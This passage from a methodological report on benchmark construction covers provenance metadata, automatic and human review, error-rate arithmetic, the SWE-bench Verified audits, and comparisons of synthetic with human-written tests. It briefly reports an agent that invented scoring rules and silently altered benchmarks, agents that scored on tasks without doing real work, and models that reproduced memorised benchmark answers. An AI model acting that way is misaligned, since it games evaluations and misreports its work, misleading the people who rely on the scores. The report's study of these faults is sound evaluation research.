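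Beaty and colleagues also looked at 155 completed attempts to see what had gone wrong before the human review. The most common failure was that the agent made up a scoring rule when a paper didn't define its scoring exactly. Missing settings for the LLM judge came second, followed by prompts the agent had paraphrased instead of copying. Less often, the agent reversed the direction of a task or silently turned a benchmark with images into a text-only one. Beaty and colleagues rank these failures without counting them, so they give no error rate.

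An invented scoring rule or a paraphrased prompt can be hard to notice because the test still runs and returns plausible scores. To address this, the team now requires the agent to cite the file or section of the paper behind each scoring function, and the workflow flags any prompt it can't trace to a specific place. A reviewer can then check a citation instead of searching the whole paper for the rule.

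Stored results helped the team find other faults after the models had taken the tests. In 23 of the 35 programs that read the LLM judges' ratings, a bug could cause the program to record a stray number from the judge's reply, or a zero if it failed to read the rating. If a judge wrote "Of the 3 stories, this one earns a 5", the program could have recorded a 3. The team fixed the programs and re-coded old ratings outside the permitted scale as missing. By its count, the bug had contaminated 0.32% of the ratings. Re-coding works for a 0 on a scale from 1 to 5, but a stray 3 looks like a normal rating, and finding it requires the judge's full reply.

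The team also found 32 combinations of model and dataset with unusable output, such as empty or endlessly repeated text. Removing them left the main results unchanged to two decimal places. The team then compared answer lengths with the configured limit, found that the limit had cut some answers short, and reran 16 datasets with a higher limit.

Even this project's own history is partly unclear. The main text names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model behind the workflow, while an appendix names Gemini 2.0 Flash for extraction and Claude Sonnet 4 for review. Both can be true if different models did different steps, but only the record of an individual run can show which model wrote a particular scoring function.

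### What documentation schemes require

A *datasheet*, one of the best-known forms of documentation, answers 57 questions about why and how people made a dataset, what it contains and who maintains it. The answers are prose, which programs can't easily compare or search. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores such information in fixed fields that a program can read. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions.

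The current version of Croissant, 1.1, can store most of the record described above. It can hold provenance for a whole dataset, a file or a single value. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* gives the example of ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with deliberately corrupted pictures. One entry names ImageNet as its source, and another names the step that corrupted the pictures. MLCommons recommends recording provenance this way but does not require it.

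In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every dataset submission to include a minimal set of fields on responsible use (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, these fields include the source datasets, the processing steps and whether any of the data is synthetic. Submissions that leave them out can be rejected.

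Under these rules, the builder in the apple example might still be unable to trace the item to its original. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a form for entering the information, requires only a stable web address for each source. The name, publisher and licence are optional. An address alone doesn't identify the version the builder copied. The required fields also describe the dataset as a whole, so authors can comply without linking any item to its original.

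The gap is larger for simulated data. Authors can document the "seeds", the prompts or the generator, and "seeds" appears to mean the data that generation started from, not a random-number seed. The guidelines also exempt executable environments from dataset hosting, so a simulator that produces tasks on demand may fall outside the rules even though it has settings, code and a checker to document.

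Checklists for benchmark quality call for explanations more than records. Bean and colleagues advise documenting changes to a reused dataset, but a paragraph in a paper can satisfy this. They also suggest publishing their completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every checklist item skipped.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers about datasets and found information for an average of 19.2 of 30 Croissant fields. People checked the results for 102 of the papers.

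| Information | Papers that state it |
|---|---:|
| Raw source data | 100% |
| Cleaning and formatting steps | 94% |
| Machine tools used for labelling | 72% |
| Plan for versions and maintenance | 51% |
| Licence | 24% |

The high figures overstate how thorough the documentation is, because a field counts as documented if the paper contains anything relevant to it. For example, "we removed low-quality questions" would count as documenting a cleaning step, even though it is too vague for anyone to repeat the step. The licence figure is probably too low, because it leaves out licences that appear only on a dataset's web page.

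Metadata fields are filled in more often when they are mandatory. In 2025, when NeurIPS first required Croissant files, it found that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information. The fields on responsible use were still voluntary, and few authors filled them in. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 11% hadn't looked at the datasets directly, so they could not have noticed a false description. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the conference's rules up to 2025 for mainly asking for descriptions of a dataset.

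A language model can help write a first draft of any missing fields later, but information that nobody wrote down is usually lost. The best system that Arda and colleagues tested scored 0.709 out of 1, and the systems tended to supply content for fields that a paper had left undocumented. The agent in AGC-Bench made a similar mistake when it invented scoring rules.

### Well-documented items can still be wrong

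An item can be traceable and still be wrong. The apple question in GSM-MC has a clear origin but a wrong answer key. A full record of an impossible airline task in τ-bench would let an outsider reproduce how an agent passes it by doing nothing. Such a record makes a fault easier to demonstrate and repair once someone has noticed it.

In AGC-Bench, Beaty and colleagues deliberately kept the source benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods, so if one of those benchmarks rewarded long answers instead of creative ones, the converted version would too. AGC-Bench's reviewers could confirm that the conversion matched the source paper perfectly and still approve a poor test of creativity.

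One of the required fields at NeurIPS does address correctness. Authors have to state which real-world concept their data should measure and give evidence that it does so reliably. A program can confirm that the field is filled in, but only someone who has examined the items can judge the evidence.

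## Automatic checks followed by human review

A complete record of where an item came from does not establish that the item is correct. Many builders verify items in two stages, running automatic checks first and then having people review all or some of the items. Automatic checks are practical to run on thousands of items, and human review is most useful when it catches faults that nobody thought to program a check for.

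### What each automatic check can find

| Check | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and solvers | Missing fields, exact duplicates, puzzles without a solution | Text that doesn't match the stored puzzle |
| Run by an agent that does nothing | A checker that accepts no work | A checker that accepts wrong work |
| Run of the reference solution | A broken environment or checker | A checker that rejects other correct solutions |
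| Answering without the context | Items a model can guess or remember | Items that only other models can guess |
| Agreement between models | Keys that strong models reject | Mistakes that the models share |
| LLM judge comparing text with record | Dropped or altered details | Mistakes that the judge would also make |

Rules and solvers give the most certain results, but only about the data they process. *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to generate 2,000 scheduling puzzles, in which a model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. A program searches the stored schedules for a time that meets every constraint, so it would not detect an error in the written puzzle, such as the omission of one person's Tuesday schedule.

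Duplicate checks have similar limits. *YANAMI* (Wang, Nong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well models follow changing instructions while they create and edit images. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the test images with those of their training set and found no exact duplicates. These fingerprints change if even one pixel changes, so the comparison can't rule out near-copies.

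A do-nothing run shows whether an agent can score without doing any work, as in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an idle agent scores 38%. A reference run uses the builder's own solution, and if that fails, something must be broken. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include an automatic solver for the reference run.

A checker can pass both of these tests and still be unfair. In SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, the hidden tests must fail on the original code and pass on the human programmer's fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a software library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires a warning with one exact wording, which the programmers settled on in a discussion that the model can't read. The test rejects the unchanged code and accepts the reference fix, but it also rejects nearly every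 other reasonable solution.

Builders can find items that are too easy to guess by withholding the context a model is supposed to need. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* for SkillGenBench, which tests whether models can turn a code repository or a long document into a skill, a reusable set of instructions. A strong model such as GPT-5 attempts each task without the source material and then with it. If it succeeds at least 20% of the time without the material, or at least 50% with it, the task goes back for rewriting. The pipeline then generates a reference skill, improves it using feedback from the test cases, and sends the task back if the skill still fails.

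This last step shows that a solution can pass, but a skill derived from the tests may also include requirements that the task never states. In one published example, a model has to write 100 invented customer profiles to a data file. The task summary lists the fields and the random seed. The solution notes add that the output must use a particular indentation to match the reference file. If the full instructions don't mention the indentation either, a model could produce the right profiles and still fail.

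Agreement between models helps builders find wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and a model gives the listed answer on 80% of the items with correct keys and 5% of those with wrong keys. The key is then wrong for 20% of the items where the model disagrees with it, compared with 0.3% of the items where the model agrees.

Builders who make a test harder by keeping the items that models get wrong also tend to keep items with wrong answer keys. *ZenGen* (2026) describes such a filter for SoMBench, a test of social reasoning. The builders rewrote short stories to change the answer to one question, then favoured versions where several models got that question wrong but still answered the others correctly. Checking the other answers helps screen out garbled stories, which would probably cause errors on those questions too. It doesn't detect a wrong key for the changed question,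 so human review is especially important after this kind of filtering.

### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A language model that gets a detail wrong when writing a text may make the same mistake when checking it. In *BENCHAGENTS*, GPT-4o both wrote and checked the scheduling puzzles and a second set made up of long writing tasks. To test GPT-4o's checks, two people labelled each item in a sample of 50 per set. An item counted as good only if both people passed it.

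| Check | Puzzles: passed by checks | Puzzles: judge agrees with people | Writing: passed by checks | Writing: judge agrees with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear wording | 99% | 96% | 84% | 80% |
| All constraints present | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Details match the record | 96% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Task is possible | 93% (by program) | – | 73% | 76% |

The judge's disagreement and rejection rates together suggest that it is often too lenient, although Butt and colleagues conclude that it is reliable. When checking whether a puzzle's details match the record, the judge disagreed with people 14% of the time but rejected only 4% of the puzzles. Wrong rejections can therefore explain at most 4 of the 14 percentage points. In the other 10 or more, the judge passed a puzzle that at least one person had rejected. The same calculation gives at least 13 points for the writing tasks.

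These minimums are approximate because the pass rates cover the generated sets, while the agreement figures cover only 50 items from each. For a sample of 50, 76% agreement has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%.

A shared blind spot would produce this kind of leniency, but the leniency doesn't prove there is one, because a judge from another company might have passed the same items. Butt and colleagues list their use of a single model as a limitation. A direct test would give the same items to judges from several model families and count how many human-identified errors each judge misses.

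### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated items are bad. A checker catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Rejected | 80 | 45 | 125 |

Of the items that pass, $20/875 = 2.3\%$ are bad. In general, if $b$ is the share of bad items at the start, $s$ the share of them that the checker catches and $r$ the share of good items it rejects, the share of bad items that remains is

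$$b' = \frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s) + (1-b)(1-r)}$$

If the checker shares many of the generator's mistakes and catches only 40% of the bad items, 6.6% of the passed items are bad. The starting quality matters even more. If half the items are bad to begin with, 17% of the passed items are bad even at the original catch rate of 80%.

The builder doesn't know these rates in advance and has to estimate them by having people review some of the passed items and some of the rejected ones. Reviewing only one group would miss either the 2.3% of passed items that were bad or the 36% of rejected items that were good. Discarding good items can change what a benchmark measures. The sharding filter, for example, tends to discard sound tasks that its model finds hard.

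People therefore need to sample both groups. In this example, they might review 175 of the passed items and find 4 bad ones, then review 25 of the rejected items and find 16. Scaling each result up to its group gives

$$875 \times \frac{4}{175} + 125 \times \frac{16}{25} = 20 + 80 = 100$$

so an estimated 10% of the original items were bad, and the checker caught 80 of those 100. Statisticians call this double sampling. A cheap measurement covers everything, and a more accurate one on a subsample corrects it. Without the correction, the builder would have taken the checker's rejection rate of 12.5% as the error rate.

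The human samples limit how precise the correction can be. Four bad items in 175 give a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 5.7%, so between 8 and 50 bad items may remain in the benchmark. If the estimate of 80 bad items among the rejected ones is right, the checker's catch rate could be between about 62% and 91%.

### How people review an item

A reviewer who sees the answer key first may look for reasons to agree with it. In *blind solving*, the reviewer answers the question before seeing the key. A mismatch then points to a wrong key, an unclear question or a mistake by the reviewer.

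SoMBench's builders used blind solving on every item. Two reviewers, drawn from a pool of 15 undergraduate and graduate students with a background in psychology, answered each item before seeing the key and its explanation. They then checked whether the story supported the answer, whether the wrong options were really wrong and, in first-person stories, whether the narrator could know what the answer assumed. A third reviewer settled disagreements. Of 3,484 items, 3,034 passed, 447 needed revision and 3 could not be fixed. *ZenGen* calls the result "expert-verified", which overstates the student reviewers' expertise, though the procedure is unusually thorough.

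The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers affects how many bad items remain in the benchmark and how many good ones the builder discards. Suppose each reviewer independently flags 80% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones.

| Rule | Bad items removed | Good items removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer decides | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Two review, a third settles disagreements | 89.6% | 0.7% |
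| Three review, any one flag removes the item | 99.2% | 14.3% |

Removing every item that any reviewer flags keeps out more bad items than having a third reviewer settle disagreements, but it also discards more good ones, so it makes sense when the builder has plenty of spare items. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers miss different faults. If an error is hard for everyone to see, adding two more reviewers barely helps, and a third reviewer who handles only disagreements never sees an item that the other two wrongly passed.

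### CAME-Bench's two stages

Yang and colleagues checked CAME-Bench, their simulated memory test, automatically and with human annotators. GPT-4.1 mini compared 200 randomly sampled steps with the planned operations behind them and passed 99.5% of the steps. Human annotators agreed with 98.25% of the answer keys they tested. Both results are encouraging, but each check covered a limited part of the benchmark.

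A pass rate of 99.5% means one failure in 200. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from almost zero to about 2.8%. Even at exactly 0.5%, with independent errors, the chance of at least one bad step in a 200-step conversation is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

Most questions don't depend on all 200 steps, so one bad step may not make any answer wrong. But some questions ask for a full day's plan, which includes a hotel, three meals and the attractions. If the answer depends on five steps, the chance that at least one is bad is 2.5% at the observed failure rate and 13% at the top of the interval.

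These calculations also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, also wrote the travel dialogue and later graded the tested systems' answers, so a phrase it habitually misreads could go unnoticed at every stage. GPT-5 mini wrote the debates, which made up half of the sample. In principle, the builders could therefore compare how strictly the judge treated its own sentences and another model's, but a single failure is too few for that comparison.

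Yang and colleagues don't say whether the sampled steps had already been through the final phase, which replaces names with indirect references. If they hadn't, the check couldn't find errors from that phase. If they had, the judge would have needed the earlier conversation, as well as the sentence and its operation, to tell which hotel a phrase like "the second hotel I mentioned" refers to.

For the human stage, four volunteers with a master's degree in computer science or at least two years' experience in AI read two travel conversations and two debates. Two of them answered each conversation's questions blind. They had instructions not to guess, and to write "cannot be answered" if a question was ambiguous or the conversation didn't contain the answer. This is a good design, because a reviewer who has to choose an answer may guess what the builder intended and hide the fault.

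Yang and colleagues then judged whether each human answer matched the key. Most matches were probably obvious, since many answers are a name or a price. But a list with one item missing required judgment, and the researchers had an interest in finding agreement. An outside judge would have made the figure more convincing.

The bigger limitation is that all four conversations came from the smallest subset, so the review covered none of the medium or large ones. These conversations average 24 questions each, so the review covered roughly 96 of the benchmark's 373 questions, and 98.25% corresponds to three or four mismatches in about 190 human answers. A large conversation runs to about 408,000 tokens, or some 300,000 words, and would take a person around 20 hours to read. STITCH, the same team's memory system, also has its biggest lead on the large subset. The builders could check that subset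 with less effort by having people read the passages behind each answer and search for every other mention of the same hotel or source.

### How much do builders review?

Other builders divide the work between programs and people very differently.

*DSBench* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise driving risks inside and outside a car. GPT-4o expanded expert-written templates into about 98,000 question-answer pairs. Experts reviewed 10% of the pairs, accepting, revising or rejecting each one. The builders admitted a whole subcategory once accepted and successfully revised pairs made up 80% of its sample.

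| Benchmark | What people reviewed | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAME-Bench | 4 of 14 conversations | Two annotators answer blind | 98.25% agreement with the keys |
| DSBench | 10% of question-answer pairs | Admit a subcategory at 80% acceptable | About 98,000 pairs admitted |
| SkillGenBench | 678 candidate tasks | Meet all five criteria | 187 kept (27.6%) |
| SoMBench | All 3,484 items | Two blind reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 3,481 kept, 447 of them after revision |
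| YANAMI-Bench | All 400 dialogues | Annotators check and correct each one | 400 dialogues |

The DSBench rule can admit a subcategory in which well over 20% of the pairs are faulty, because reviewers correct only the pairs they read. Suppose a subcategory has 1,000 pairs, and the experts sample 100, accepting 60, repairing 20 and rejecting 20. The subcategory meets the 80% threshold. If the other 900 pairs are of similar quality, 180 need repair and 180 should be rejected. After the experts discard the 20 they rejected, 360 of the remaining 980 pairs are faulty, or 37%.

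This is an example and not an estimate of DSBench's error rate, since most subcategories may have done much better than the minimum. The builders chose the final test's 3,000 scenes from the larger set for being representative and high-risk. That selection may have removed some faults, but it does not replace checking every chosen item. Reviewing all 3,000 would have taken less work than reviewing the 10% sample of 98,000.

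SkillGenBench's pipeline included three model-based checks, yet 72% of the resulting candidate tasks that people inspected failed at least one of the builders' five criteria. The criteria covered difficulty, clear instructions, measurable success, thorough test cases, and tests that are consistent and don't reveal the answer. Some tasks failed only because they were too easy, so 72% isn't the rate of wrong answer keys.

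A high acceptance rate, such as SoMBench's 87% before revision, can reflect good items or lenient reviewers. One way to tell which is to add items with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

It is practical for people to review every item in many benchmarks because a test needs far fewer items than a training set. Wang and colleagues had people verify all 400 dialogues in their test but relied on automatic checks for 400,000 training dialogues. This division is sensible because a few bad training examples usually do little harm, while each bad item in a 400-item test can change the score by a quarter of a percentage point.

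When full review is too expensive, reviewers can check a random sample. If they find no faults in $n$ randomly chosen items, the fault rate is probably below $3/n$, so they would need 300 items without a fault to support a claim of less than 1%. The sample also needs to cover every subset and every kind of item, because a clean sample of short conversations provides little evidence about long ones.

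### What wrong keys do to a score

Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key and $a$ the model's true accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on all items. On items with a correct key, the model scores $a$. On the others, a correct answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer earns a point only if it happens to match the wrong key. If that happens with probability $q$, the measured score is

$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,q$$

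With 10% wrong keys, a perfect model scores 90%. On questions with four options, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81.3% if its wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options ($q = 1/3$).

Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. If $q$ is the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $1 - e(1+q)$. In the same example, a lead of 6 points appears as 5.2. The order stays the same, which is one reason rankings are often correct even when errors make the scores wrong.

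The models' ranking can change if $q$ differs between them. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, but one belongs to the model family that wrote the keys and tends to make the same mistakes. If its wrong answers match wrong keys 90% of the time and the other model's match 20% of the time, they score 73.8% and 72.4%. This 1.4-point lead doesn't reflect a difference in ability, and it matters mainly when models' scores are close.

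STITCH leads by about 35 points on the large subset of CAME-Bench, which has long conversations. An error rate of 2% in the answer key, or even 10%, couldn't produce a lead that big. The lack of human checking there makes the exact scores doubtful, but it doesn't explain the lead. The overlap between STITCH's labels and the plan behind the text remains the more serious concern.

### SWE-bench Verified

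Few benchmarks have had as much human checking as SWE-bench Verified, so its history is a good guide to what review can and can't achieve. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and on whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

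The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the tasks were removed for these or other serious problems. OpenAI took 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. It accepted that the strict rule would also remove some good tasks.

The review improved the benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise is due to the new set's larger share of quick fixes, but scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, as expected when reviewers remove impossible tasks.

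The audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI published in February 2026 was more thorough. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description reports a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the reported bug fails. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

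Those 82 tasks alone are 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so the full share could be higher.

That is far more than the reviewing rule should have left. If two thirds of the original tasks were bad and each reviewer independently had the 80% catch rate and 5% false-flag rate from the earlier table, only about 2% of the tasks that survived three reviews would be bad. The share would reach 16% only if each reviewer caught just over half of the bad tasks, or if all three often missed the same ones.

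Automatic checks and human reviewers seem likely to miss the same overly narrow tests. A reviewer who reads a test next to the reference solution sees that they match. To notice that the test is unfair, the reviewer has to think of a different valid solution and realize the test would reject it. This is harder because the developers weren't necessarily experts in the software they were reviewing. By 2026, the auditors could start from tasks that a capable model had repeatedly failed.

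Reviewers also tend to find the faults they are asked about. The two rating questions were about whether a task would treat a correct solution unfairly. A developer who noticed that a test would accept a wrong solution could report it only in a free-text field. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. They report that such errors, combined with other faults, made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

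Reading the tasks could not reveal the third problem, contamination, because it depends on each model's training data. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini reproduced one task's description and exact code change when given only the task's identification number.

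Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse. One task requires a new setting, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't call for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software's developers had added the setting around version 4.1. A model that hadn't memorized this could write a good solution and still fail. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

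The flaws mattered less when models were weaker. At a score of 33%, GPT-4o failed about 334 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, or about 95 failures. If that model failed all 82 flawed tasks, it failed only about 13 others. The best score had risen by 6 points over the previous six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

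Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark separately, describes its error rate as "relatively low". That is fair compared with the original SWE-bench, but 16% is too high to distinguish models a few points apart. Epoch AI also points out that selecting clearly described tasks has made the test less like ordinary programming. Around 90% of the tasks are fixes an experienced engineer could finish within an hour.

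OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and has asked other developers to do the same. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs evaluations on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. The benchmark can't show which of two leading models is the better programmer, but it can still show large differences among weaker agents in the ability to make small repairs to Python code. Those agents score far below the level where flawed tasks account for most failures.

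## Comparisons of converted, generated and human-written tests of the same skill

Two tests of the same skill can give different results, even if every item in both is sound, because their builders used different methods. Several studies allow a comparison, though each covers only some of these methods. The most carefully controlled study compares human-written items with items generated freely, without a simulated world.

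### Reading tests written by people and by a model

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) recreated parts of two reading tests that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP's questions require counting, comparing or calculating. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about the same Wikipedia passages, so the main difference is who wrote the questions.

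CondaQA also contains edited passages. In one original, a fire destroys nearly everything a musician owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. A bundle consists of one question with the original passage and three edited ones, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all four.

GPT-4 Turbo did badly when given the instructions written for crowdworkers. The researchers got better results by splitting the job into small steps, generating eight questions per passage and filtering them with further calls to the model. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final generated questions valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared a sample of these with the human-written questions. For CondaQA, they accepted 64.5% of the generated questions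 and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, they accepted 81.2% and 78.1%. Each group had just over 30 questions, so these gaps amount to only one or two questions, and the generated questions looked about as good as the human-written ones.

Most models still scored higher on them.

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA bundles, human-written | CondaQA bundles, generated |
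|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

The gap of 17 to 24 points on DROP probably overstates how much easier the generated questions are. On the larger set from which the human-written sample came, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, only about 7 and 4 points below their scores on the generated questions. The generated questions had also been filtered to keep only those on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, and removing ambiguous questions tends to make a test easier. A model's familiarity with its own style doesn't seem to explain the gap, since GPT-4 Turbo, which generated the questions, gained no more on them than GPT-4o did.

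Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Their evidence on ranking is weaker than their evidence on difficulty. Llama falls from first to last on the CondaQA bundles, but its scores correspond to 22 of 43 bundles and 16 of 44, a difference that could be due to chance. On DROP, the five models rank in the same order on both versions.

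Reviewing the questions one by one wouldn't have revealed that the generated tests were easier. The reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines, and the generated questions followed them closely, often in a simpler way than the crowdworkers' questions did.

### Memory tests with the same systems

Yang and colleagues ran the same 14 systems on their simulator-generated CAME-Bench and on two older tests, LongMemEval and LoCoMo. On all three tests, every retrieval and memory system used GPT-5 mini and could pass it at most 4,096 tokens of retrieved text. Language models also wrote much of the conversation in the older tests, so the study doesn't compare simulation with human writing.

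CAME-Bench reports F1 and the other two report accuracy, which makes it safer to compare ranks than scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s ranks on the two tests and $n$ is the number of systems. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The published scores give these values, with a small adjustment for ties.

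| Tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|
| CAME-Bench small subset and LoCoMo | 0.77 |
| CAME-Bench small subset and large subset | 0.66 |
| CAME-Bench large subset and LoCoMo | 0.47 |
| CAME-Bench small subset and shortest version of LongMemEval | 0.39 |

Results on the small subset correlate at least as strongly with results on LoCoMo as with those on the large subset, even though the same simulator produced both subsets. Conversation length may therefore matter as much as the method of construction. Qwen3, which can read 256,000 tokens at once, drops from fourth place on the small subset to thirteenth on the large one, where conversations average 408,000 tokens. However, with only 14 systems, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance, and the LongMemEval sample has only 50 questions.

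Most systems' scores on MemoryAgentBench, which consists largely of converted datasets, can't be compared directly with their scores on the other three tests. Hu and colleagues ran their retrieval systems with GPT-4o mini and usually let them retrieve ten chunks, which can total about 40,000 tokens. A system's lower score on MemoryAgentBench could come from the weaker model, the different amount of text or the test itself. The MemoryAgentBench results also don't include STITCH, the memory system from the CAME-Bench paper. The published data therefore can't be used to rank memory systems across all four tests.

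Three models that read the history directly, without a memory system, do appear in both papers.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CAME-Bench, small (F1 × 100) | 80.4 | 71.2 | 31.5 |
| CAME-Bench, large (F1 × 100) | 21.2 | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| LoCoMo | 81.1 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| LongMemEval, 115,000 tokens | 82.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| LongMemEval as rebuilt for MemoryAgentBench, 355,000 tokens | 63.3 | 55.7 | 30.7 |
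| MemoryAgentBench, updating facts | 53.0 | 20.5 | 25.0 |

Models rank in mostly the same order, but their scores differ greatly even when the questions come from one source. GPT-4.1 mini scored 20.0% on a LongMemEval sample with 115,000 tokens of history and 55.7% on the rebuilt version, which is three times as long and should be harder. GPT-5 mini scored lower on the rebuilt version. The two teams used different questions and prompts, so these scores don't show how the conversion affected performance.

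GPT-5 mini's lead on most of these tests is also weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because it is generally the most capable of the three models. The test of updating facts may differ from the others in a more specific way, since GPT-4o mini beats GPT-4.1 mini on it but loses on the other five.

### Artificial and realistic tests with long documents

Researchers have tested more models on long documents than on agent memory. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a script hides a fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text, and the model must find it. These tests are easy to generate, and their correct answers are known in advance. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether results on them predict performance on more realistic tasks, such as summarising legal documents or answering questions about novels. Many of the realistic tasks were converted from older datasets.

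Across 35 models given inputs of about 128,000 tokens, no artificial task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. Results for individual models also show that the needle test can be misleading.

| Model | Finding a needle | Answering from retrieved passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 43.6 |
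| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 2.4 |

Most models found either nearly every needle or almost none in the needle-in-a-haystack test, so it couldn't distinguish good models from very good ones. Adding distracting needles helped. The best predictors of scores on the realistic tasks were converted question-answering datasets, in which the passage containing the answer was mixed with others that a search engine had retrieved as relevant. Scores on one of these, HotpotQA, rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels, though some of that agreement may come from the shared question-and-answer format. Scores on citation and learning from examples were only weakly related to scores on the other realistic tasks, so no single test could have predicted them all.

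A model must also be able to use the facts it finds. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests this separately from retrieval by inserting distracting text between the evidence and the question in short maths, reading and programming tasks. Five models did substantially worse on the longer versions even when they could repeat all the evidence word for word.

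Later work suggests that a better artificial test can come much closer to realistic ones. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hides one invented biography among many others, so the text to be found (the needle) resembles the text around it. Its test, LongBioBench, has a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET over 12 models and 0.559 with RULER, an older artificial test. LongBioBench therefore resembles HELMET more than it resembles RULER, but these figures don't show how well RULER itself predicts HELMET. The study also identifies two features that make older tests too easy: needles that don't fit the surrounding text and needles that are numbers.

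*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports even higher figures for a set of small artificial tests. One of them, a needle test, has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the average of several realistic benchmarks. Another artificial benchmark, OOlong-synth, reaches only 0.17, so "synthetic" is evidently too broad a category to be useful here.

Results are less encouraging when the models being compared are very similar. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods for extending how much text a model can handle. Every method scored nearly perfectly on RULER's needle tasks from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so those tasks gave little help in choosing between them, even though the methods differed significantly on realistic tasks.

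### Templates that generate fresh variants

Some builders combine conversion with simulation by turning an existing problem into a template. Jay's snowball problem from GSM8K shows how this works. If Jay makes $a$ snowballs an hour, $b$ melt every 15 minutes and he wants $T$, the time he needs is

$$t = \frac{T}{a - 4b}$$

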